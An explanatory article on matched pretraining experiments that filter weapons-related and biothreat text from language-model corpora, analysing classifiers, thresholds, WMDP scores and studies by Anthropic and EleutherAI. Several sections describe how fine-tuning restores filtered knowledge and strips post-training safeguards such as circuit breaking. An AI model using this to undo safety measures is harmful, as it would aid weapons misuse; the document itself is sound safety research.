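# Matched pretraining experiments: what language models lose and keep when text is filtered from their training data

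## How a matched pretraining comparison works

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to each token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) that might come next. Developers build such a model in stages, and pretraining is the first and usually the largest. During pretraining, the model processes a corpus, a collection of text that can run to hundreds of billions of tokens, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The loss measures the model's prediction error as the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026),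 a statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes pretraining as the key stage in which models develop their core knowledge.

Pretraining data filtering removes text from the corpus before training starts, for example so that a model will know less about biological weapons. Researchers can't tell from a list of deleted documents what a model would have learned from them, so they train a matched pair of models from scratch, with the same architecture, recipe and number of tokens. The only difference is that the baseline is trained on the original corpus and the filtered model on what remains after the removal.

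Post-hoc unlearning needs only one pretrained model, which is trained further so that it does badly on a chosen subject and keeps its other abilities. But fine-tuning, which is continued training on a smaller, chosen body of text, tends to bring the subject back quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an explanation by Jain and colleagues (2023) that later training usually learns a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain intact underneath. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes from the unlearning literature that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. A model pretrained on filtered text has much less knowledge of the subject to recover, though it still has some, because filters miss documents and neighbouring subjects overlap. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied a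 common unlearning method to models pretrained without most medical text, and it raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to regain that knowledge by only a third to a half.

### From corpus to matched pair

The experimenter first chooses a forget domain, the knowledge to keep out of the model, and a retain domain, the knowledge to leave intact. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain and paid special attention to biology within the retain domain, because an imprecise filter damages closely related knowledge first.

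Next, the experimenter scores every document for how likely it is to belong to the forget domain. The scorer that needs the least compute is a blocklist, a list of terms that rarely occur outside the subject. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, needs more compute but is more accurate. In some of their filters, O'Brien and colleagues sent only documents with at least two listed terms to the classifier, so most of the corpus skipped the slower check. The experimenter then picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

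An invented corpus of 100 equally long documents, 10 of them targets from the forget domain, shows how the filter's threshold affects what is removed. At one threshold, the filter flags 12 documents, 8 of them targets. Precision, the share of removed text that was a target, is 8/12, or 67 per cent. Recall, the share of target text that was removed, is 8/10, or 80 per cent. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. Lowering the threshold until the filter flags 25 documents, including all 10 targets, raises recall to 100 per cent but reduces precision to 40 per cent and F1 to 0.57.

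The looser setting can still be the better choice despite its lower F1, because F1 weighs the two errors equally and a safety filter need not. If two leftover documents are enough to teach a model the subject, removing 15 harmless ones may be worthwhile, but if they teach next to nothing, it is wasteful. Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 as their default and studied other settings separately. O'Brien and colleagues erred on the side of removing too much.

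The scores also depend heavily on the documents used to test the filter, so a filter's F1 is at best a forecast that has to be checked by comparing the trained pair. When O'Brien and colleagues added ordinary web pages to a test set of scientific papers, the precision of their blocklist fell from 58 to 44 per cent while recall hardly changed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took the classifier with the best F1 on their machine-written test documents and used it as a second step behind another classifier. The resulting filter did not lower the trained model's score on weapons-related questions. They suspect that real pretraining text differed too much from the test documents.

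After filtering, the experimenter adds other text, called the refill, to replace what was removed. Both models then train from scratch with the same settings. Some recipes end with midtraining, a short stage on higher-quality text. The filter has to cover that stage too, since scientific papers are often concentrated there. The experimenter then tests both models on both domains. A useful filter leaves a wide gap between the models on the forget domain and almost none on the retain domain.

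### What replaces the removed text

In the invented corpus, the filter removed 12 documents and left 88, including two it should have removed. The baseline model still trains on all 100. There are three ways to handle this difference in the amount of training data.

| Treatment | Documents read | Distinct documents | Readings of target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no filter | 100 | 100 | 10 |
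| Filter, train on fewer tokens | 88 | 88 | 2 |
| Filter, repeat remaining text | 100 | 88 | about 2.3 |
| Filter, draw from a larger pool | 100 | 100 | about 2.3 |

The simplest option is to train on fewer tokens, but this confounds the effect of the filter with the effect of shorter training. A model trained on 12 per cent less text should be slightly worse at most things, so a small loss of general ability may have nothing to do with which documents were removed. Shorter training also makes the filter look slightly more effective on the forget domain than it is. Token-level filtering has a similar problem. Rathi and Radford leave the documents in place but cancel the learning signal from the medical tokens inside them, so the model processes the same amount of text but learns from less of it.

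Repeating some of the remaining text equalises the count. O'Brien and colleagues did this by running their filtered models through the corpus slightly more than once, to match the baseline's 550 billion tokens. The filtered model then sees some documents twice where the baseline sees new ones, and a model generally learns less from a second reading. The repeats can also include documents that the filter missed. With 12 repeats drawn at random from 88 documents, each missed target has a 14 per cent chance of being repeated, which gives the 2.3 in the table.

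Drawing from a larger pool avoids repetition. Chen and colleagues built their filtered set from a larger initial collection, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. In the invented case, the experimenter would need about 114 documents to end up with 100 that pass the filter. But the baseline was not trained on the 12 replacements. If they happen to be good text on mathematics, the filtered model may beat the baseline at mathematics because of them. The replacements have also passed through the same imperfect filter, so they include a few documents it should have removed.

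However the experimenter refills the training set, the gap between the filtered model and the baseline reflects two changes, because 12 documents were removed and text was added in their place. A third model could separate the two effects, for example one trained with 12 random documents removed and the same kind of refill. Any change in that model cannot come from the topic of the removed text. The refill matters more as the filter removes more text. It hardly matters when the filter removes one document in a hundred, but Rathi and Radford's sweep of thresholds went up to half of all tokens.

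The choice of replacement text also matters. A filter aimed at dangerous biology removes a lot of science, so if general web pages replace it, the filtered model sees less scientific text overall. To limit this, O'Brien and colleagues refilled the midtraining text of one of their models with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then cleared. These documents are close in subject to the removed ones, which allows a cleaner comparison of the knowledge the model is meant to keep. They probably also make the experiment a harder test of the filter, because a model can learn some of the forget domain from closely related text.

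### Yardsticks

Most of these experiments do not test dangerous knowledge directly. They use a proxy evaluation, a test of harmless knowledge that stands in for it. The best known is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions whose biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers topics next to bioweapons. With four options, blind guessing gives 25 per cent, so the interesting quantity is how far a model stands above that. Chen and colleagues express it as

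relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (baseline accuracy − chance).

If a baseline model scores 45 per cent on a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25, and a filtered model scores 35, the drop is ten points, 22 per cent of the baseline's score, or half of the baseline's margin above guessing. All three descriptions are correct, but they sound very different. The last measure is also unstable when the baseline is weak. If the baseline scores 30 per cent, a one-point change in the filtered model's score moves it by a fifth. Rathi and Radford dropped multiple-choice tests for their smaller models because the baselines were too weak for the results to be informative.

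A model can also beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, and that about a third of the questions were answered correctly by each of three unrelated models that were shown only the options. They dropped those questions for one version of the test. For another they used cloze evaluation, which scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to its text. The model runs once per option and is never shown the options together, so it cannot compare them and exploit their wording. The experimenter divides each answer's log-probability by its length, because otherwise short answers would win, and counts the highest value as the model's choice. Cloze evaluation is harder for every model, including the baseline, and it excludes questions such as those with "all of the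 above" among the answers.

Loss on held-out text from a domain avoids the problem of chance because any improvement lowers it, however weak the model is. If a model gives the true next token a geometric mean probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which here is 4. Glarou and Jaggi also use loss on exam questions, measuring how improbable the text of the correct answer is under the model. At their model sizes, this loss can still change when accuracy is near chance. But it is not obvious how a rise in loss of 0.2 on medical papers would affect the model's answer to a patient's question. Rathi and Radford add that loss somewhat favours their own method, since filtering acts directly on the quantity being measured. They therefore also tested their largest models on exam questions and free-response tasks.

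Experimenters convert loss into the effective compute slowdown, which is easier to grasp. It is how many times more compute a filtered model used than an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss in the forget domain. To calculate it, they plot the forget-domain loss of unfiltered models of different sizes against the compute used to train each, with both axes logarithmic, and find where the line reaches the filtered model's loss. If a filtered model took 100 units of compute to train and the line reaches its loss on medical text at 2 units, the slowdown is 50.

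The last measure is tamper resistance, the amount of fine-tuning needed before a model shows the knowledge it was meant to lack. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens of medical papers a model must train on until its loss on other medical papers equals that of the unfiltered reference model. O'Brien and colleagues instead fix a large amount of fine-tuning and measure how much the filtered model's test scores rise. Both tests measure how hard the knowledge is to restore, and every model in Glarou and Jaggi's study reached the unfiltered loss within the fine-tuning allowed. Such tests may overestimate the difficulty, since someone with a better method might need less fine-tuning, a limitation that O'Brien and colleagues concede for their own tests.

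### Random seeds and released models

A random seed sets the random parts of a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the text, so two runs on identical text with different seeds produce slightly different models. Ideally, an experimenter would train several baselines and several filtered models, then compare the difference between the groups with the variation within each. Hardly anyone can afford to do this at scale. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a $476,000 compute contract, and Bengio and colleagues list expense and slow feedback among the main obstacles to this kind of research.

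The usual design has one pretraining run per condition, and the error bars in the papers can mislead readers about this. Glarou and Jaggi average over three fine-tuning seeds but pretrained their models with a single seed, which they list as a limitation. The error bars in O'Brien and colleagues' plots come from repeated attacks on the same trained models. Neither measures variation between pretraining runs. The limited number of test questions also adds noise. On the trimmed WMDP-Bio set, which has 868 questions, an accuracy of 35 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

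Training each model only once matters little for large gaps on the forget domain, particularly when they recur across several filters or model sizes. It matters more for the claim that a filter did no harm elsewhere, because that claim rests on small differences. Four of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored between 47 and 54 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 47 for the baseline. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused a seven-point gain. The replacement text or random variation between runs seems a likelier cause, but with one run per model there is no way to tell which.

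Even with one run per condition, a matched comparison is far more informative than a comparison of two released models. Magnusson and colleagues argue in *DataDecide* (2025) that the effect of data is hard to isolate in off-the-shelf models because those models also differ in optimizer and modelling decisions. They instead pretrained a controlled suite covering 25 corpora and 14 model sizes of up to a billion parameters, where the small models need little enough compute to repeat with different seeds.

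O'Brien and colleagues' results show how much a comparison with a released model can overstate a filter's effect. One of their filtered models answered 40 per cent of the full WMDP-Bio set correctly and the matched baseline answered 53 per cent, so the filter and its refill account for at most 13 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a released model of similar size from Meta, got 72 per cent, which is 32 points above the filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the rest of that gap to the released models' larger amount of training data and more carefully tuned training settings.

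## Weapons-related text removed at several filter thresholds

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Chen and colleagues tried to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on safeguards for its models, commits the company to limiting the spread of such information because it could help people with only basic technical training build weapons of mass destruction. Chen and colleagues tested several filter thresholds, pretraining a separate filtered model from scratch for each one.

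### Choosing a classifier

They built five kinds of scorer, two of them in two versions.

| Scorer | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text gives a score | A small model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted constitutional classifier (two versions) | A model reads a written definition of harmful content and flags text that fits it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
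| Holdout loss (two versions) | Compares how well two models predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Classifies by the word pairs the document contains | Orders of magnitude less compute than the small model |
| Named-entity string match | Measures how densely names from a list occur | The least compute of all |

The written definition is called a constitution. Anthropic also uses constitutional classifiers to screen conversations with its released models. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its staff first describe prohibited uses, permissible uses related to the threat, and clearly permissible uses. They then generate synthetic examples of each and fine-tune a model on them. The prompted version uses only the written definition, without fine-tuning.

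Holdout loss needs a "canary" model that has been fine-tuned on harmful CBRN text or given examples of it in its prompt. If an ordinary model has a perplexity of 12 on a document and the canary has 8, the document probably resembles the harmful text. If both have a perplexity of 12, the harmful text didn't help the canary predict the document, which is probably about something else.

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing their scorers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse harmful requests, wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Chen and colleagues tested six scorers, leaving out the string match, which they had designed to catch only a subset of harms. A prompted classifier had the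 highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and tried the other scorers only in combination with that classifier.

### A better classifier and a worse filter

Chen and colleagues compared three filters by pretraining models on the text each one left. The first used only the fine-tuned classifier. The second added the string match in parallel, which did not consistently improve the result, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing the listed names. The third used the prompted classifier as a second step, and the models trained on its output did slightly better on weapons-related questions than the unfiltered baseline.

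Besides the mismatch between real and synthetic documents, they suggest that harm may be too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn what counts as harmful from labelled examples. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a similar mismatch for a different classifier, which screens conversations about nuclear topics. Real conversations often fell into grey areas that were hard to capture in synthetic data.

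Another possibility, which the paper does not discuss, is that the prompted classifier worked correctly and the benchmark measured something broader than harm. If the prompted classifier checked only documents that the fine-tuned one had already flagged, it could only return documents to the corpus. The filter worked without this second check and failed with it, so the returned documents probably contained much of what the weapons-related questions test. Those documents could still have been harmless, because WMDP is only a proxy evaluation, and an ordinary virology textbook would also help a model answer its questions.

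Removing text on a subject shouldn't teach a model more about it, so the small rise above the baseline is probably noise or an effect of the replacement documents.

F1 was a poor predictor here, even though the synthetic documents came from the same two question sets that Chen and colleagues later used to test the trained models. The classifier with the highest F1 made the filter worse. The gap between 0.96 and 0.94 was also small, and both scores were measured on a test set with a far larger share of harmful text than a web corpus has.

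A filter's precision depends heavily on the share of harmful text in the corpus. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful documents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its F1 is 0.95. In a corpus where one document in a thousand is harmful, it flags about 51 documents per thousand, only about one of them harmful, so its precision is about 2 per cent. A classifier with a slightly lower F1 on the balanced test but far fewer false alarms could be the better filter. Testing on a labelled sample of the actual corpus would reveal this, but such a sample is laborious to build because harmful documents are rare.

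Only two of the six scored classifiers were used in a pretraining run, and the prompted one was never used on its own. The experiment did not test whether FastText, which had a lower F1 and needed a tiny fraction of the compute, would have produced a similar model.

### The curve over thresholds

Chen and colleagues used only the fine-tuned classifier and trained models at a range of thresholds. For each threshold, they plotted the relative score on weapons-related questions against the relative score on a harmless ability. A relative score of 1 means filtering caused no change, and 0 means the filtered model scores no better than guessing.

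The formula for multiple-choice tests needs a chance level, which prose and code do not have. For those they used perplexity:

relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / baseline perplexity).

If perplexity on code rises from 4.00 to 4.04, the score is 2 − 1.01, or 0.99. Higher is better in both formulas, but the units are different. On the weapons-related questions, where the baseline was 8.7 points above chance, a score of 0.99 would mean that accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For perplexity, it means that the average loss per token of code rose by about 0.01, and it is harder to tell how much ability the model lost as a result. A curve that stays close to 1 on prose or code is therefore weaker evidence of preserved ability than it appears to be.

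In a good trade-off, the weapons score falls quickly as the threshold is lowered, while the harmless score stays near 1 until the threshold is very low. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in natural science, which they measured with the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, so they used natural science to compare the three filters.

However, they saw no apparent harm to natural science, prose, code or MMLU as a whole at any of the thresholds they plotted for the chosen filter. The most likely explanation is that these thresholds mostly stopped short of the point where the damage to chemistry and biology becomes clear.

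Mathematics was the exception. Filtering lowered scores at some thresholds and raised them at others. There is no obvious reason for mathematics to depend on weapons-related text, and even if it did, scores should fall steadily as the filter removes more. The variation probably reflects chance differences between training runs, a noisy test, or the replacement documents. These factors also affect the other curves, where a reader could easily mistake them for an effect of the filter.

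### From 33.7 to 30.8 per cent

The headline result comes from a single threshold, 0.939. At that setting, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. Guessing scores 25, so the relative score is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67,

which is the 33 per cent reduction that Chen and colleagues report.

A rough correction for guessing gives a better sense of the filter's effect. Suppose a model has learned the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this estimate, the baseline had learned about 11.6 per cent of the answers and the filtered model about 7.7 per cent, or about a third fewer.

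The drop shows that removing the flagged text reduced something the test measures, but it is weak evidence about dangerous ability because the baseline had little such ability to lose. The baseline's 33.7 per cent is below the score O'Brien and colleagues got on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest option. Neither model was anywhere near useful to someone with bad intentions, so the experiment could not test whether filtering removes that usefulness.

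Chen and colleagues attach an error of ±0.4 points to each accuracy. This probably describes something narrower than ordinary sampling error, such as variation between repeated evaluations of the same model. Reducing the sampling error to 0.4 points would take about 14,000 independent questions, and WMDP has far fewer. The 2.9-point drop is probably real, because both models answered the same questions, which cancels part of the sampling error, but its exact size is less certain than the ±0.4 suggests.

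They also chose the threshold from a curve based on the same tests they used to report the result. When every point on a curve is noisy, the one that looks best tends to do so partly by chance. Training a new pair of models at 0.939, or testing with a second set of weapons-related questions, would give a fairer estimate.

Large models can start from much higher scores. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, lists scores for Muse Spark of 88.4 per cent on the biology part of WMDP and 85.6 per cent on the chemistry part. If a filter removed a third of the margin above chance from a model that scored 88.4, the model would still answer about 67 per cent of the questions correctly. The loss at that scale could be smaller or larger than a third, since a larger model might learn more from the documents a filter misses or depend more on the removed ones, and an experiment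 at one model size can't show which.

Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium" and do not give the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the share of the corpus that the filter removed at any threshold. Without that share, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the filter reached its result by removing a little of the corpus or a lot. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of precision, but it does not show how much target text the filter missed.

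They also did not test how much of the reduction someone could undo by fine-tuning the filtered model on harmful text or by putting the information in the prompt, and they name this as future work. O'Brien and colleagues tested fine-tuning in their study of 6.9-billion-parameter models. O'Brien, the study's first author, has since argued in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can still use either method.

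### Filters in released models

OpenAI and Meta have said that they filter pretraining data for released models, but neither has published a matched comparison. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o on its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to its *gpt-oss* documentation. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might. Without a matched model trained on unfiltered data, we can't tell whether the filter helped or the model would have been too weak to reach the threshold anyway.

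Meta's results are harder to interpret. Meta credits Muse Spark's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to a combination of pretraining data filtering, later safety training and system-level guardrails. Filtering is an odd explanation for refusals, because a model that never learned a subject would tend to answer badly, and later training usually teaches models to decline. Muse Spark's WMDP-Bio score was close to those of GPT-5.4 (88.7) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.1), and Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached "high risk" before safeguards. Either the filter targeted much narrower material than WMDP covers, or it removed too little to affect the score.

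Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) that the large companies could run such experiments but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

Anthropic has not published measurements of a filter in a production Claude model. In the knowledge-based part of its weapons evaluations, it gave Claude Opus 4 search and research tools. Even a perfect filter would change only what is stored in the weights, so a model with such tools may still find some of the missing material and reason about it.

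Anthropic's later view of filtering is less favorable than that of Chen and colleagues. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument", mainly because it produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted a version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it for everyone else would have to pretrain twice, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio developed an alternative that stores each sensitive subject in a removable part of the network. It matched filtering on next-token prediction at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic has not used it in any production model. Anthropic also says that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither method can separate them cleanly.

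## Biothreat text removed from 6.9-billion-parameter models

Chen and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning could restore a filtered model's missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* takes this as its main question. It is by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, who posted it in August 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Unlike Anthropic, they released their models, so other researchers can check the results.

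O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, watch how people use them or stop anyone from training them further. Safeguards added after pretraining tend to fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text). The researchers expected a filtered model to resist fine-tuning for longer.

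### The training text

Every model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens, about 410 million documents, from DCLM, a corpus of English web pages already filtered for quality by its makers. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens. Half of these tokens came from web pages not used in pretraining, about 30 per cent from academic text (mostly scientific papers and Wikipedia), and about 20 per cent from collections of instructions, questions and answers.

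The team based this mixture on the midtraining recipe of OLMo 2, another open model, but included more science so that the baseline would do well on WMDP-Bio and there would be knowledge for a filter to remove.

### The blocklist and the classifier

WMDP also includes 24,453 papers on subjects close to bioweapons and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the bioweapons-related papers and then to check that each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They kept the 6,178 terms that were concentrated in those papers. They searched the pretraining documents for these terms by string matching, which needs no GPU. The 91.58 per cent of documents that contained fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks.

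The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that scores text rather than generating it. A classifier trained only on WMDP's papers might have learned to recognise scientific papers in general and missed the same knowledge in a news article. To prevent this, the team used a smaller Llama model to rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also added to the training data about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist flagged and Llama 3.3 70B then labelled.

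Those labels give a rough estimate of how often the blocklist is wrong, though they contain errors too. Llama labelled about 8,500 of the 75,000 flagged pages, or 11 per cent, as relevant, even though it was instructed to include borderline cases. If that sample is typical, removing every flagged web page throws out about eight harmless pages for each relevant one.

The classifier scores each document between 0 and 1, and the team removed every document that scored above 0.0105. This threshold removes even a document that the classifier estimates has only a 2 per cent chance of being a target. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and one chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document.

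O'Brien and colleagues built two main versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every flagged document. It removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of midtraining documents. The weak filter treats pretraining text the same way but sends flagged midtraining documents to the classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. It removed 4.96 per cent of midtraining documents and replaced them with cleared ones. Ten elevenths of the weak-filter model's training text still went through the strong filter, so the name is a little misleading.

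These percentages count documents, and the share of tokens could be quite different. The scientific papers in the midtraining mixture average about 370 tokens, which suggests that many are only abstracts. The web pages average about 1,200. But a longer document has more chances to contain two listed terms.

### What the filters removed

Most of the documents removed from the midtraining text were scientific papers, typically on medicine, public health and virology. In small random samples of what the weak filter removed, the team found a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code, and a set of English-to-French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. The pandemic explains some of these mistakes. The team suspects translation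 exercises confused the classifier because it was trained only on English.

The researchers did not measure precision or recall on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, and they acknowledge that the filters probably have a high false-positive rate. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the targets. Most of these targets were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the blocklist may catch a smaller share of forum posts or lecture notes.

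They also trained and released a model with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5, at which the two-stage filter removed only 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents and 2.02 per cent of midtraining documents. Comparing it with the other models would show how much of the heavier filtering was necessary, but the paper's grid of results does not include this model.

### What filtering cost

One training run took about 3.14 × 10²² floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83 per cent as many. The weak filter took 0.61 per cent, because its pretraining stage needs only string matching. About half of the 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations were used to rewrite papers to train the classifier, which a developer would not have to repeat for a bigger corpus.

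Filtering looks more demanding when measured in machine time. The full filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18 per cent of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours that one training run took. Much of the filtering time probably went on work that GPUs don't do, and a better-organised run would use fewer GPU-hours. A developer also needs to filter the corpus only once, however many models it trains on it.

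### Cleaning the biology test

Always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions, so a model can easily do well on them while knowing little biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave the three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50 and 55 per cent, about twice the rate of blind guessing. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left a "robust" set of 868.

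| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

*Accuracy in per cent. Guessing scores 25.*

Filtering lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points and on the robust ones by only about 9. Some of the shortcut questions probably test knowledge, because filtering out biology text should hardly affect test-taking tricks. A model that knows virology can often spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question, and familiarity with the vocabulary may help too. The robust set is therefore a stricter test, but it leaves out some questions that test real knowledge.

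For the cloze version, the team removed 197 questions that OpenAI's o3 model identified as making no sense without the answer options, which left 1,076.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed text that teaches how multiple-choice tests work. To check this, the team trained the baseline and the weak-filter model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, filtered with the blocklist to remove anything close to the forget domain. Both gained about two points on the robust set, so the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

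### Four combinations of filters

An appendix compares every combination of the one-stage and two-stage filters across pretraining and midtraining. The general tests are MMLU, PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene).

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio robust | WMDP-Bio cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
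|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Blocklist | Both stages (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

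*Accuracy in per cent.*

All four filters lowered the biology scores by similar amounts, 6 to 9 points on the robust set and 10 to 12 on the cloze set. Averaged over the two tests, the filters differ by only about one point, which is too little to rank them with one training run each. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that blocklist-only filtering suppresses the knowledge most.

The two biology tests give very different estimates of how much the models still know. On the robust set, the baseline scored 18 points above chance and the weak-filter model scored 9, so the weak filter removed half of the margin. On the cloze set, the weak filter removed about 84 per cent of the margin and the strong filter removed all of it.

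Part of the difference comes from the format. A model that sees four options can rule out the odd ones with some general biology, and the robust set still contains questions that one or two of the larger models could guess. Cloze evaluation prevents this by hiding the options, but it can also miss knowledge, since a model may have learned a fact and still give a low probability to the test's wording of it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose training data had not gone through this filter, scored 65 per cent on the robust set and only 46 per cent on the cloze set. A cloze score at chance is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems, and the robust score probably overstates the filtered models' knowledge.

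Among the general tests, the clearest loss is on MMLU. The two models with blocklist-only midtraining lost about 1.7 points, while the weak-filter model lost 0.1. This difference is plausible because the classifier returns harmless science to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues say they prefer the weak filter because of its small loss on MMLU.

The weak-filter model also beat the baseline by 1.8 points on the average of the four general tests, and nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA. But the paper reports two LAMBADA scores for the baseline, 47.1 in this grid and 51.9 in the experiment with extra multiple-choice training, while the weak-filter model scored about 54.1 in both. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from how or when the team tested the baseline.

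The team tested harmless biology knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions and reported that filtering had only minor effects on these and the other general tests. The two subjects have about 450 questions in total, so the test could easily miss a loss of two or three points. The team also left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. That is sensible for a test of unrelated knowledge, but an imprecise filter would do the most damage in those subjects.

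The filters removed nearly a tenth of the documents with little harm on these tests, and the team took this as a sign that filtering too little is the more common mistake. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because benchmarks of common sense and school subjects can't detect the loss of a virology review or a page on the economics of a pandemic.

### A baseline that stopped at 50 per cent

O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline until it passed 50 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test, then used the rest of their budget on filtered versions instead of trying to build a strong model. On the robust set the baseline scored 43 per cent, against 58 for OLMo 2 7B and 52 for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has fewer parameters.

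This matters less for whether the filter worked, because the comparison is matched and the unfiltered model performed well enough for a loss to be measurable. It matters more for anyone hoping to use the same filter on a far larger model, and researchers have since debated how well filtering would work at that scale. Another team later reused the unfiltered model in a study of text about AI.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

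The team fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the papers that WMDP's makers had collected. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models stayed clearly below the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues define tamper resistance this way. They avoid the word "robustness" because they expect that enough good text would teach the subject to any model.

For comparison, the researchers added a safeguard called circuit breaking to the unfiltered baseline after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a model so that text on the topic to be forgotten scrambles its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A variant adds latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs those activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

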